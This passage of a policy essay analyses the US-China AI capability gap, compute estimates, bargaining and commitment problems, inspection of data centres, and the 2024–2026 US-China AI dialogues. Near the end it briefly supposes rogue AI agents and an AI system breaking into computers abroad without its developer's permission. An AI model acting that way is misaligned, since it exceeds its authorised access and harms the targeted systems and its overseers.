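Taken alone, the first two rows suggest that DeepSeek was at most two months behind, but the last three imply a longer lag. The mathematics result is also weak evidence of a Chinese lead, because the test has only 30 problems and a difference of five percentage points is just one or two of them. A test also stops being useful for comparing good models when they all score above 90 percent.

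Private tests are harder to prepare for. A developer can tune a model for well-known public tests, or train it by accident on questions that have leaked onto the internet. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software test. Secrecy doesn't explain every low score, though, because DeepSeek also did badly on the hacking challenges in the table, which are public.

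Kimi K3 showed the same pattern more clearly. On the 35 tests that Moonshot published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 and the newer Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up. But when UK AISI / CAISI (2026) asked K3 to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, it never managed to run its own code on the target. The best American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2 percent overall on that test, while the American average was 76.2 percent.

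Distillation could produce this kind of unevenness. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge and programming, which would not teach it much about breaking into computers. Chinese models in general may no longer have this weakness. By late October, a DeepSeek model ranked second in the world on a cybersecurity test, and Moonshot's newest Kimi was only three points behind the best American model on a general index, according to *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026). K3 had failed a different cybersecurity test in July, so the two results do not show how much Chinese models improved.

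DeepSeek's R1 came out a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025). Anthropic used a wider set of tests and put the lag at six months. Epoch AI has found since January 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. But GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out about eight months apart, also differ by about 8 points, so the same difference in ability can equal four months or eight, depending on which models are compared. Epoch AI's estimate also compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones.

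The gap between released models can understate the US lead, because companies hold some models back. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, gives an example. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, slightly outscored Opus 4.6, released in February, so the public gap was under two months. But by February Anthropic already had Mythos, a much stronger model, for its own use. Counting Mythos, the commenter puts the gap at about six months. That estimate is more useful to a government worried about what its rival's best AI can do, but outsiders usually learn it only later.

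**What China could do alone.** A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and its partners (2026) finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China produces with its own chips, researchers and data from what it gets through smuggling, distillation and other American sources. They conclude that an American government thinking of slowing down needs to know how large the gap would be if it did, which today's scores do not measure.

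The United States and China also compete for users, and the United States could be losing customers at home to Chinese models even if it is six months ahead in models. The same House report finds that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, though much of this use is hard to track.

### How much computing power each side has

Every estimate of compute puts the United States far ahead, but the ratios vary because they compare different things.

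| Comparison | Chinese side as a share of the American side |
|---|---|
| AI computing power made in China and that of US firms, 2026 (McGuire) | about 2% |
| Huawei's output and Nvidia's, 2026 (an analysis cited by Anthropic) | 4% |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre and SpaceX's Colossus 2 (Epoch AI, November 2026) | about 7% |
| China's AI sector and America's, if Washington tightened its controls (a study cited by Anthropic) | about 9% |
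| DeepSeek and its competitors (its founder, Liang Wenfeng) | about 25% |

The first two rows cover what China can make and show how little it would have if it lost all access to foreign chips. But Chinese companies also buy, smuggle and rent American chips. Clark's answers to Congress mention $16 billion in Chinese orders for one Nvidia chip in early 2025 and a $390 million fraud case in Singapore over servers that may have been meant for DeepSeek. The Decoder reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of having access to Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips. Nobody publishes a reliable total for compute that companies use secretly or rent through intermediaries.

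Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* compares only one site in each country. Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China, and Colossus 2, in Tennessee, is the largest in the world. The comparison is better evidence of how large a model each country could train at one site than of its total compute. Epoch AI has no obvious stake in the result, and outsiders can check parts of such an estimate because large data centres are visible from above and use a lot of power.

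The compute figures are hard to reconcile with the estimates in months. Egan reports that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of capability about every eight months. At that rate, a company with half the leader's compute should be about eight months behind, and a company with a tenth of it about 27 months behind. The estimates put Chinese companies much closer than that. Distillation, rented chips, excellent engineering, or tests that overstate Chinese models' abilities could explain the difference, and each implies a different future for the gap.

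### Why neither government can settle the question

The United States can test more of China's models than China can test of America's. CAISI can download Chinese open-weight models and run them on its own machines. It cannot do this with models that Chinese companies have not released, and Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models to themselves. American companies also gave CAISI versions of their models, including Mythos, with some safeguards switched off so that it could measure their full abilities.

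Beijing has to judge American models mainly from what companies release, and they don't release their strongest models. It may use spies to learn about those. Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that Chinese agents have an easier job than American ones, because American laboratories have poor security and the United States, as an open society, places more limits on counterintelligence. Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate and have close ties to their government.

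Even a good spy cannot count algorithms or model weights the way an analyst counts missiles. If a spy stole the weights, the other government could test the model, but having the model would also shrink the gap that government was trying to measure.

Officials also have reason to distrust what the other side tells them. Arnold expects a state that fears sabotage to understate its progress, perhaps with false information. Chinese companies that want customers have an incentive to exaggerate theirs, so Washington could receive understated and exaggerated accounts from China at once. American claims are no easier to interpret. Someone who wants tighter export controls can cite a narrow lead as a warning or a wide one as proof that the controls work. American companies can tell investors that they are far ahead and tell regulators that China is right behind them.

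### The bomber and missile gaps

American officials made similar mistakes about the Soviet Union. At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, the Soviet air force flew the same few Bison bombers past the crowd more than once, and American observers took them for a much larger force. Analysts soon predicted that the Soviet Union would have as many as 800 heavy bombers by 1960, but it ended up with fewer than 200. In the meantime, Congress gave the US Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested.

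American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956. Their photographs of nine bomber bases showed no Bison bombers. This reassured Eisenhower, but the flights were secret, so he could not show the public why he was less worried than his critics.

American fears of a missile gap followed the launch of Sputnik in October 1957. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and in 1958 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. That August, the first successful American spy satellite, part of the Corona programme, returned film that covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961 American analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the real number was probably four.

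The missile gap had been in America's favour all along. Deputy defense secretary Roswell Gilpatric said so publicly in October 1961, so Moscow knew its bluff had failed. A year later Soviet missiles were in Cuba, and many historians think Khrushchev put them there partly to make up for a weakness that was now public. Accurate information at first gave the weaker side a reason to try to catch up quickly by dangerous means, though it later made the 1972 limits possible.

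Satellites can count data centres, as they once counted missiles, but they cannot show what a model can do. Correcting the US estimate of the missile gap also took until nearly four years after Sputnik. AI models can go through several generations in that time, so an equally slow answer about a lead of six or eight months would come too late to be useful.

An open-weight model is in some ways better evidence of a country's AI capabilities than a satellite photograph, because a rival can run the model and test what it can do. If Chinese companies stop releasing their best models with open weights, the US government will lose its best evidence of how capable Chinese AI is.

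### How disagreement about the lead affects a bargain

A dispute over the size of the gap can prevent a deal even when both governments fear losing control of AI. In the earlier race-or-restrain example, the leader had an 80 percent chance of winning and the laggard 20 percent, and both preferred restraint once the chance of losing control passed about 17 percent. Now suppose the laggard trusts the tests on which its models do well and puts its own chance of winning at 40 percent, while the leader still puts its own at 80 percent. The two estimates add up to 120 percent, so at least one government is wrong, but neither can prove that the other is.

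With a 40 percent chance of winning, the laggard would see racing without an accident as worth 0.52 instead of 0.36. Restraint is still worth 0.3 to it, so it prefers restraint only if the risk of an accident is above 42 percent. At a risk of 25 percent, the laggard would need a payment of 0.09 to make up the difference, but the leader gains only 0.07 from restraint.

| Laggard's view of its chance of winning | Risk above which it prefers restraint unpaid | Payment it needs at 25% risk | Risk above which some payment would work |
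|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | none | 17% |
| 30% | 32% | 0.03 | 22% |
| 40% | 42% | 0.09 | 26% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.15 | 31% |

The two sides can still reach an agreement if they disagree modestly about the laggard's chances. At a risk of 25 percent, the leader can offer enough if the laggard puts its chances at 30 percent, but not if it puts them at 40 percent, even though the technology is the same.

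The laggard also has a reason to sound more confident than it is. If it believes its chance is 20 percent, it would accept restraint without compensation at a risk of 25 percent, but by claiming 30 percent it might collect 0.03. The leader knows this and will discount the laggard's claims, even when they are true. James Fearon described this problem in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, where he argued that states can fail to reach a bargain both would prefer because each has private information about its strength and a motive to misrepresent it.

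Fearon was writing about armies, which a state can sometimes parade to prove its strength. Proving strength in AI is usually riskier. If Washington let Chinese experts test its best unreleased model, they might accept that they were far behind, but they would also learn what was possible and could train their own models on its answers. Beijing would take a similar risk by revealing its own strong model, and might also prompt tighter export controls. Each government could therefore prefer to leave the other mistaken about its strength.

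### When more information makes a race worse

The two governments might raise the risk of an AI disaster by learning more about each other's AI. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled several teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how careful to be. Care slows a team down, but if the winner was careless, the AI may cause a disaster that harms everyone. The three researchers were surprised to find that the risk was lowest when the teams knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own.

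The simplest version of the model has two teams whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1. Each team chooses a safety level, also between 0 and 1. The team with the higher capability minus safety wins, and the chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's safety level. If each team thinks its rival winning would be as bad as a disaster, a leader that knows both capabilities sets its safety level equal to its lead, because any more would let the other team win. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is therefore 70 percent. If the teams are level, both abandon safety. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is 67 percent. If neither team knows any capabilities, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent.

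Ignorance helps in the model because a team that cannot see how close the race is does not know when it has to cut corners. But this result depends on strong assumptions. Real governments already know something about their own AI, and they can negotiate, which the teams in the model cannot do. The model also assumes that a small advantage decides the whole race.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager relaxed that last assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, the better performer is more likely to win but may still lose. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely, as it might if AI leads compound. They also found that rivals have more reason to hurry when they learn that they are close, but can relax when they learn that they are far apart, because the leader is safe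 and the laggard has little hope of catching up by taking risks.

The reaction to Kimi K3 fits the second case. Axios quoted an analyst who expected the model to "trigger some code red". It also reported growing calls in Washington to regulate frontier models. Tougher safety rules, it said, might slow American companies while China sped up, but looser ones would make a dangerous release more likely. The government tests published the following week suggested a wider gap, at least in hacking, which gave American companies less reason to rush.

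Both models describe rivals that have made no agreement, but in the example above, a shared estimate of the lead would help the two governments agree on a payment. The estimate's effect therefore depends largely on when they get it. If they jointly tested their best AI models and found a wide gap, Beijing might accept less and Washington would have room to be more careful. A narrow gap would give each a new reason to speed up, unless they had already agreed how to respond.

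## Whether an agreement can hold while the balance shifts

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on the size of the gap between them, it could change soon after they signed a treaty. The country that had gained ground would then have less reason to keep promises it made when it was weaker. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer fails because one of them will later have the power and motive to break it.

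### Fear of a worse peace

Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used the commitment problem to explain preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. He assumes that both states know each other's strength and that neither wants conquest for its own sake. The declining state fights because it fears the terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if the rival would never attack it. The rival can promise not to demand those terms, but nobody can force it to keep that promise.

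Before 1914, German leaders feared that as Russia grew stronger, it would press harder in the Balkans and threaten their ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have gained by promising restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise once its army had grown. Fearon thinks this problem made Berlin more willing to risk war, though he sees other causes of the First World War as well.

The problem is worse when a concession itself shifts power. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for some tiny islands he thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to demand more, and the two countries went to war. If Washington asked China to dismantle its largest training clusters, China would face a similar choice, because the clusters help it resist the next demand. Fearon adds that this leads to war only when even the smallest possible concession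 causes a large jump in the military odds. A country can shut down chips in small lots, so China could stop partway if the United States began asking for more.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found one mechanism behind all these cases. Peace saves what a conflict would destroy, and the two states can share that saving. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts in a single period by more than the saving. Powell also argues that indivisible prizes do not in themselves explain war. Two states could draw lots for such a prize, with odds that matched their chances in a war, and both would do better than by fighting. The obstacle is that the loser might refuse to hand over the prize. Sole control of superintelligence could be a prize of this kind.

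*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems significantly increase the risk of war before any state builds it.

### How fast power can shift before a deal breaks

Suppose two states divide a prize, such as influence over the matters they dispute, that is worth 1 in every period. If the declining state starts a conflict now, it has probability p of winning the whole prize for good. If it waits one period, that probability falls to p′. Conflict reduces its payoff by c in every period from then on, and it values next period's gains at a fraction δ of today's.

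Fighting now is worth (p − c)/(1 − δ) to the declining state. If it waits, the rising state will later offer only what the declining state could then get by fighting, which is p′ − c per period. The rising state can make waiting more attractive by giving up the whole prize today, but it has nothing more to give. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + δ(p′ − c)/(1 − δ), and no offer can satisfy the declining state if

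p − δp′ > (1 − δ)(1 + c).

This is Fearon's condition with the cost of conflict spread over time instead of incurred all at once. With δ = 0.9 and c = 0.2, the limit on the right-hand side is 0.12. The table compares a sudden fall in the declining state's chances with the same fall in four steps.

| Change in the declining state's chance | p − δp′ | Share of the prize it needs this period | Does the deal hold? |
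|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.20 at once | 0.32 | 3.00 | No |
| 0.50 to 0.43 | 0.113 | 0.93 | Yes |
| 0.43 to 0.35 | 0.115 | 0.95 | Yes |
| 0.35 to 0.26 | 0.116 | 0.96 | Yes |
| 0.26 to 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.60 | Yes |

In the sudden case, the declining state would need three times the entire prize to make up for what it is about to lose, whereas in the gradual case the rising state can provide enough compensation at each step.

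In both cases the two states start out equally strong, yet the deal fails when one of them is about to fall behind. A state whose chance stays at 0.20 scores only 0.02 on the same test, so its rival can easily satisfy it. Slowing the shift can therefore partly substitute for parity. A limit on the speed of change would reassure whichever state expected to lose ground, which is China if the American lead is growing and the United States if China is catching up.

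But on the gradual path, the rising state has to give up more than nine-tenths of the prize for three periods, and after the fourth step the declining state gets nothing. An American government with a growing lead would find it hard to make such large concessions early, and China would have good reason to doubt any that came later.

The result also depends on several assumptions:

- Both states know the chances and see the decline coming. American and Chinese officials may disagree about both.
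- The winner of a conflict keeps the prize for good. Sabotage of a data centre might only delay the rival.
- Conflict is cheap enough to be worth considering. If it meant nuclear war, c would be greater than p and the declining state would rather accept nothing than fight. If it meant sabotage at a cost of only 0.05, the limit would drop to 0.105. The first three steps in the table would break the deal, and the fall would have to take at least five.
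- The rising state makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, so it keeps everything that peace saves.

The last assumption matters most. In Powell's version of Fearon's model, the declining state makes the offers and keeps the saving. If conflict also reduced the rising state's payoff by 0.2 per period, the limit in that version would be 0.48, and even the sudden fall would leave room for a deal. A veto for the weaker country might have a similar effect if the stronger country could not later take it away.

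Nobody can reliably estimate p for a conflict over AI, but the model still gives a reason to slow AI development apart from the risk of accidents. A rule that made companies wait between generations of AI models, as Amodei proposes, would give the two governments more time to adjust their bargain before the balance changed again.

### What an inspector learns

A government will accept a slow shift only if it can tell that the other side is not secretly speeding up. Inspectors could check, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspection is the main obstacle to agreement. Inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating, but if they see too much, the inspecting state may learn how to attack or outbuild the country it is inspecting. If detecting cheating requires more access than that country can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

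In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. The inspecting state would know at once if the other began to arm, and could respond just as it would have without a deal. Until then, both would save the cost of arming.

A state that obstructs inspectors to protect its security can wrongly appear to be hiding weapons, as Iraq did. Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but his officials kept obstructing inspectors at his palaces and at the office in charge of his personal security. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

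When Washington and Moscow negotiated the 1987 treaty banning land-based intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The two sides settled for less access and agreed to use a sensor at a missile factory that could show whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

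An AI agreement would need something like that sensor for data centres. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a rule that would make both countries declare large training runs in advance. To check compliance, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers could also show which sites do military work and where a country is short of computing power, which would be very useful to a government planning sabotage.

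Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) examines how technology with both civilian and military uses affects cooperation between states. Daley uses their comparison of missile silos, which are easy to recognise, with biotechnology, where the same tank can make beer, vaccines or a weapon. Data centres fall in between. They are as easy to spot as silos, but nobody can tell from outside what their chips are doing.

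Unlike a missile inspector, who cannot take the missile, someone with enough access to a data centre might leave with a copy of a model's weights. Aarne and Petrie, who propose secure processors to monitor AI chips, note that a thief might need to compromise only one secured chip to extract a powerful model, whereas a state would have to compromise many to train one in secret. Inspection would therefore be especially risky for the leader, whose models are more worth stealing. The laggard would have more reason to worry that inspectors were choosing targets.

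Daley wants technical and institutional safeguards that separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the inspected country check what the inspectors have taken. He admits that nobody knows whether they would work against a determined government. Even a record of total chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the record and analyse it later with better AI.

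Even with better technology, governments also have to decide how much doubt they should accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Neither figure came from an expert on detecting explosions. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors.

### Who gains from each kind of limit

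The same limits rarely affect unequal countries equally. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) says that governments negotiate for disarmament, stability or advantage, and have often pursued agreements that serve more than one. An agreement that favours one side can therefore still attract the other. War on the Rocks has also questioned whether arms control must preserve parity and symmetry.

| Limit | Effect on the gap | Whom it favours |
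|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling | Closes as the laggard reaches the ceiling | Laggard |
| Fixed ratio | Stays the same in proportion | Whoever would lose an open race |
| Equal percentage growth | Same in proportion, larger in absolute terms | Leader |
| Equal additions | Shrinks in proportion | Laggard |
| Whoever crosses a threshold pauses | Shrinks while the leader waits | Laggard |
| Everyone pauses when anyone crosses | Stays where it is | Leader |

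The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025 would set the same limit on training for everyone, but better algorithms would still give the leader an advantage. At the pace of improvement that Egan reports, an eight-month lead in algorithms would let the leader get about twice as much from the same training run.

The height of the ceiling also affects how closely each side has to watch the other. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons would matter less. An AI ceiling near the present frontier would also need less monitoring than one far below it, because a side that cheated would gain less over a rival that already had powerful AI. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because they fear that a higher one would allow a catastrophe.

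**Fixed ratios.** The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best-known attempt to set unequal limits on military strength. It allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan had wanted seven tons for every ten American tons but settled for six. American codebreakers had been reading its telegrams and knew it would accept that ratio. In return for Japan's concession, the United States and Britain agreed not to expand many of their Pacific bases, which made Japan's smaller fleet more secure close to home.

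The treaty had no inspections and did not need them. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and British officials expected to hear of any new one from spies or other sources. They might miss a small excess in tonnage, but that would not matter much. The same governments failed to limit aircraft and armies, which were much harder to check. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would reveal what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

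Some Japanese admirals defended the ratio because American shipyards could have built far more than five ships for every three of Japan's. Others saw it as a humiliation, and they eventually won. In December 1934, Japan gave two years' notice that it would leave the treaty. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito described his government's aim as "the discontinuance of the ratio system". Tokyo wanted an "agreed common upper limit" instead, according to *FULL SECURITY*, a newspaper report of the time. When the other powers refused, Japan walked out of the London naval conference in January 1936.

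According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders were convinced that they could win the race that followed. In 1940 Congress approved an enormous new fleet. Japanese planners expected their navy to fall from about 70 percent of America's strength in late 1941 to about 30 percent in 1944. While the ratio lasted, it had protected Japan from such a decline. Rapid declines of this kind break deals in Fearon's model, and this one, together with the American oil embargo, helped persuade Japan to attack in December 1941.

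A ratio based on today's computing power might give China about a tenth of the American total, whereas the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three-fifths of the American tonnage in capital ships. Beijing seems unlikely to accept so small a share, even if it expected to do worse without a treaty.

Negotiators could define equal growth in computing power as equal percentages or equal amounts, and that choice would decide most of the outcome. Suppose the United States has ten units and China has one. If both may double their total every year, after three years they have 80 and 8. If both may instead add ten units a year, they have 40 and 31. Equal percentages would suit Washington but leave China permanently behind, while equal amounts would suit China if it could get the chips.

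**Thresholds.** A pause that begins only when AI reaches a dangerous level requires no sacrifice before then. IFP proposes a version in which governments decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too risky. Governments would then encourage companies that crossed a threshold to move people and chips to safety research or to using existing AI. People who disagree about whether AI will ever become that dangerous could still agree on what to do if it did.

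Much depends on who has to pause. If the rule binds only the country that crosses the threshold, the leader will probably have to stop first while the laggard catches up. If both countries must stop when either one crosses, the leader can keep its advantage and choose when the freeze begins. Pausing only the first country to cross would suit the commitment problem best, because it prevents a sudden jump in power and still lets the laggard gain ground. But it relies on knowing what a company's most advanced AI can do, which is the hardest thing to verify.

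### What outsiders could check now

New chips are the best place to start because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Scher and colleagues would track them from the factory and require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Finding the chips that companies already own would be harder. Scher and colleagues would use sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers, spies and short-notice inspections. They reject voluntary declarations because each country would assume the other was hiding chips. The table shows roughly how long a hidden cluster would need to reach the two limits in their draft: 10²² calculations, where approval is required, and 10²⁴, where the ban begins. It assumes each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second.

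| Hidden H100s | Approximate cost | Time to reach the approval level | Time to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | $3 million | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 7 hours | 1 month |

The rule on 16 chips would therefore do little to stop small experiments, but it would make a banned run very slow. A thousand hidden chips would be much more dangerous, since inspectors would have only a month to find them before the first banned run was complete. Daley similarly argues that if monitors detect a run only after someone has finished and copied the model, they have detected it too late to give a warning.

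Large training runs at known sites are much easier to check. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside employees, question them and examine the hardware. Inspectors could also use AI agents to search a company's data for violations. The article compares an unapproved run under these conditions to a plane trying to take off without air-traffic control noticing, which is reasonable if inspectors know about the site. But the AI agents would also expose nearly everything the company wants to hide, so a government might refuse them from a rival even if it accepted them from its own regulators.

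IFP's recommendations suggest that verification between rivals is less ready than the article's title implies. IFP calls for prize competitions, test hardware and a first fully verifiable data centre, which would be unnecessary if the technology already existed. It also wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor foreign computing power without permission, and officials to use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Joint tests would be a sensible use of that dialogue, because each side could learn what a device reveals before installing it anywhere sensitive.

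Aarne and Petrie calculate that if inspectors took apart one in every thousand of the secure devices meant to monitor chips, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one bad device in a batch containing a thousand bad ones. If only a hundred were bad, the chance would be about 10 percent. Inspecting at that rate would discourage large-scale tampering, but it would not protect a model that a thief could extract through one device.

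### What would escape them

Inspectors would not detect better algorithms, which would weaken any limit on training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a training run the size of one that is harmless today would achieve in three years what takes 27 times as much computing power now. To hold capability steady, the two countries would have to lower their limit from 10²⁴ calculations to about 4 × 10²² by then. Hidden clusters would become more useful every year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was alone equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

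The draft agreement would ban some research as well as large training runs. Its supporters believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods. These measures might catch a large programme, but they would be much less likely to catch a few researchers with a good idea. Each government would also find it hard to let the other question its best scientists.

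Using AI to do AI research is the activity most likely to cause a sudden shift in power, and it is among the hardest to check safely. A data centre running thousands of AI agents for customers may look much like one running thousands of agents to design the next model. Both use finished models, and the research needs no large training run until it has succeeded. Inspectors could tell the two apart by reading what the agents were doing, but that would expose the work a laboratory most wants to protect.

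A country could also break the agreement openly. Scher and colleagues would let existing data centres keep running permitted AI, and they accept that this would let a government restart development sooner. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay a restart by a decade or more, but would also end many harmless uses. Japan had to wait two years after giving notice before the naval limits expired, and then needed years more to build ships. A government with working data centres could restart within weeks, so its rival would need to be able to respond very quickly or have good reason to believe that it would stay in the agreement.

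## What the United States and China have agreed while unequal

The United States and China have set up ways to talk to each other about AI and promised to keep people in charge of certain military decisions. They did this while the United States was ahead. None of their AI agreements so far limits what either country may build, so none would need inspectors.

| Date and place | What they agreed | Kind of agreement | Could the other side check it? |
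|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | To exchange views on AI risks | Communication | Nothing to check |
| November 2024, Lima | People control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Restricts a use | No |
| May 2026, Beijing | To start a government dialogue on AI | Communication | Yes, by whether officials meet |
| September 2026, Washington | A regular dialogue and a channel for incidents | Communication | Partly, since a victim would notice some unreported incidents |
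| November 2026, Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions, according to Washington | Restricts a use | No |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | "Guardrails", according to Trump | Undefined | Not until the two sides define them |

### The Geneva talks and the nuclear pledge

On 14 May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for what both governments called the first meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. They issued no joint statement. The White House called the talks "candid and constructive" and said its officials had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China's foreign ministry said its delegation had objected sternly to American restrictions on Chinese AI. It also said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing the technology. The two governments later talked of a second round, but Biden left office before it took place.

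Joe Biden and Xi Jinping went further when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and for prudence in developing military AI. China's account included the same two points. The nuclear commitment is still the only specific restriction on AI use that both governments have announced in matching terms.

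The United States gave up nothing by making the pledge, because it had already made the same commitment, as had Britain and France, in 2022. The new element was the agreement of China, which an American official had publicly urged, along with Russia, to match the commitment in May 2024.

Neither country can verify the other's promise, because it cannot see how the other's command system reaches a decision. The promise also doesn't cover the steps before the decision. An AI system could detect an apparent attack and recommend a response, and a president with a few minutes to choose might simply accept its advice. Both governments will probably keep the promise anyway, since hardly any leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war. But a government might prefer automatic retaliation if it were afraid enough of losing its leaders in a first strike.

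The United States and China made the pledge two months before DeepSeek released R1. By Anthropic's figures, the American lead until then was 18 months. If those figures are right, the two countries made their clearest commitment on AI when the gap between them was unusually wide, which counts against the idea that agreement follows parity.

### Beijing and Washington, 2026

After Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry said that he and Xi had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. According to Geopolitechs, the White House did not formally announce the dialogue at first, but Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent more or less confirmed it in interviews. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thought that starting to build institutions for "mutual vulnerabilities" was one of the summit's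 less noticed but profound achievements.

The dialogue's first session took place during trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. China's Ministry of Commerce's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* says the dialogue is part of the existing trade consultations, and that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng lead it. The ministry called this the first dialogue, but both governments had described their Geneva meeting two years earlier the same way, so in effect they had started again. Officials agreed to hold another session by the end of November and to set up a channel for AI incidents.

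The two governments announced these results in nearly the same words at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House said a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" would next meet "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council said an "AI Dialogue" would next meet "in November 2026". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology super intelligence. Neither the Chinese text nor Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used the term.

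The difference is harmless in a dialogue but could cause trouble in a treaty. If a treaty limited "super intelligence", one government could apply the term to every large model, while the other could use the usual, narrower meaning and say that nothing it had built was covered.

The incident channel is the most practical result so far, but much about it is still undecided. Bessent told CNBC in September that he wanted to discuss protocols for rogue AI agents and for non-state actors, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026). Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would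 happen after an alert.

Washington and Moscow settled such questions in a short agreement on nuclear accidents, signed in September 1971. Each promised to notify the other at once of any unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and of unidentified objects on its warning systems if these could lead to war. Each also had to give notice of missile tests that would go beyond its own territory towards the other. The AI channel needs a similar list of events to report. An obvious first entry would be an AI system that, without its developer's permission, breaks into computers in the other country.

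A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China had declined a call between the two defence ministers. At the September summit, the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

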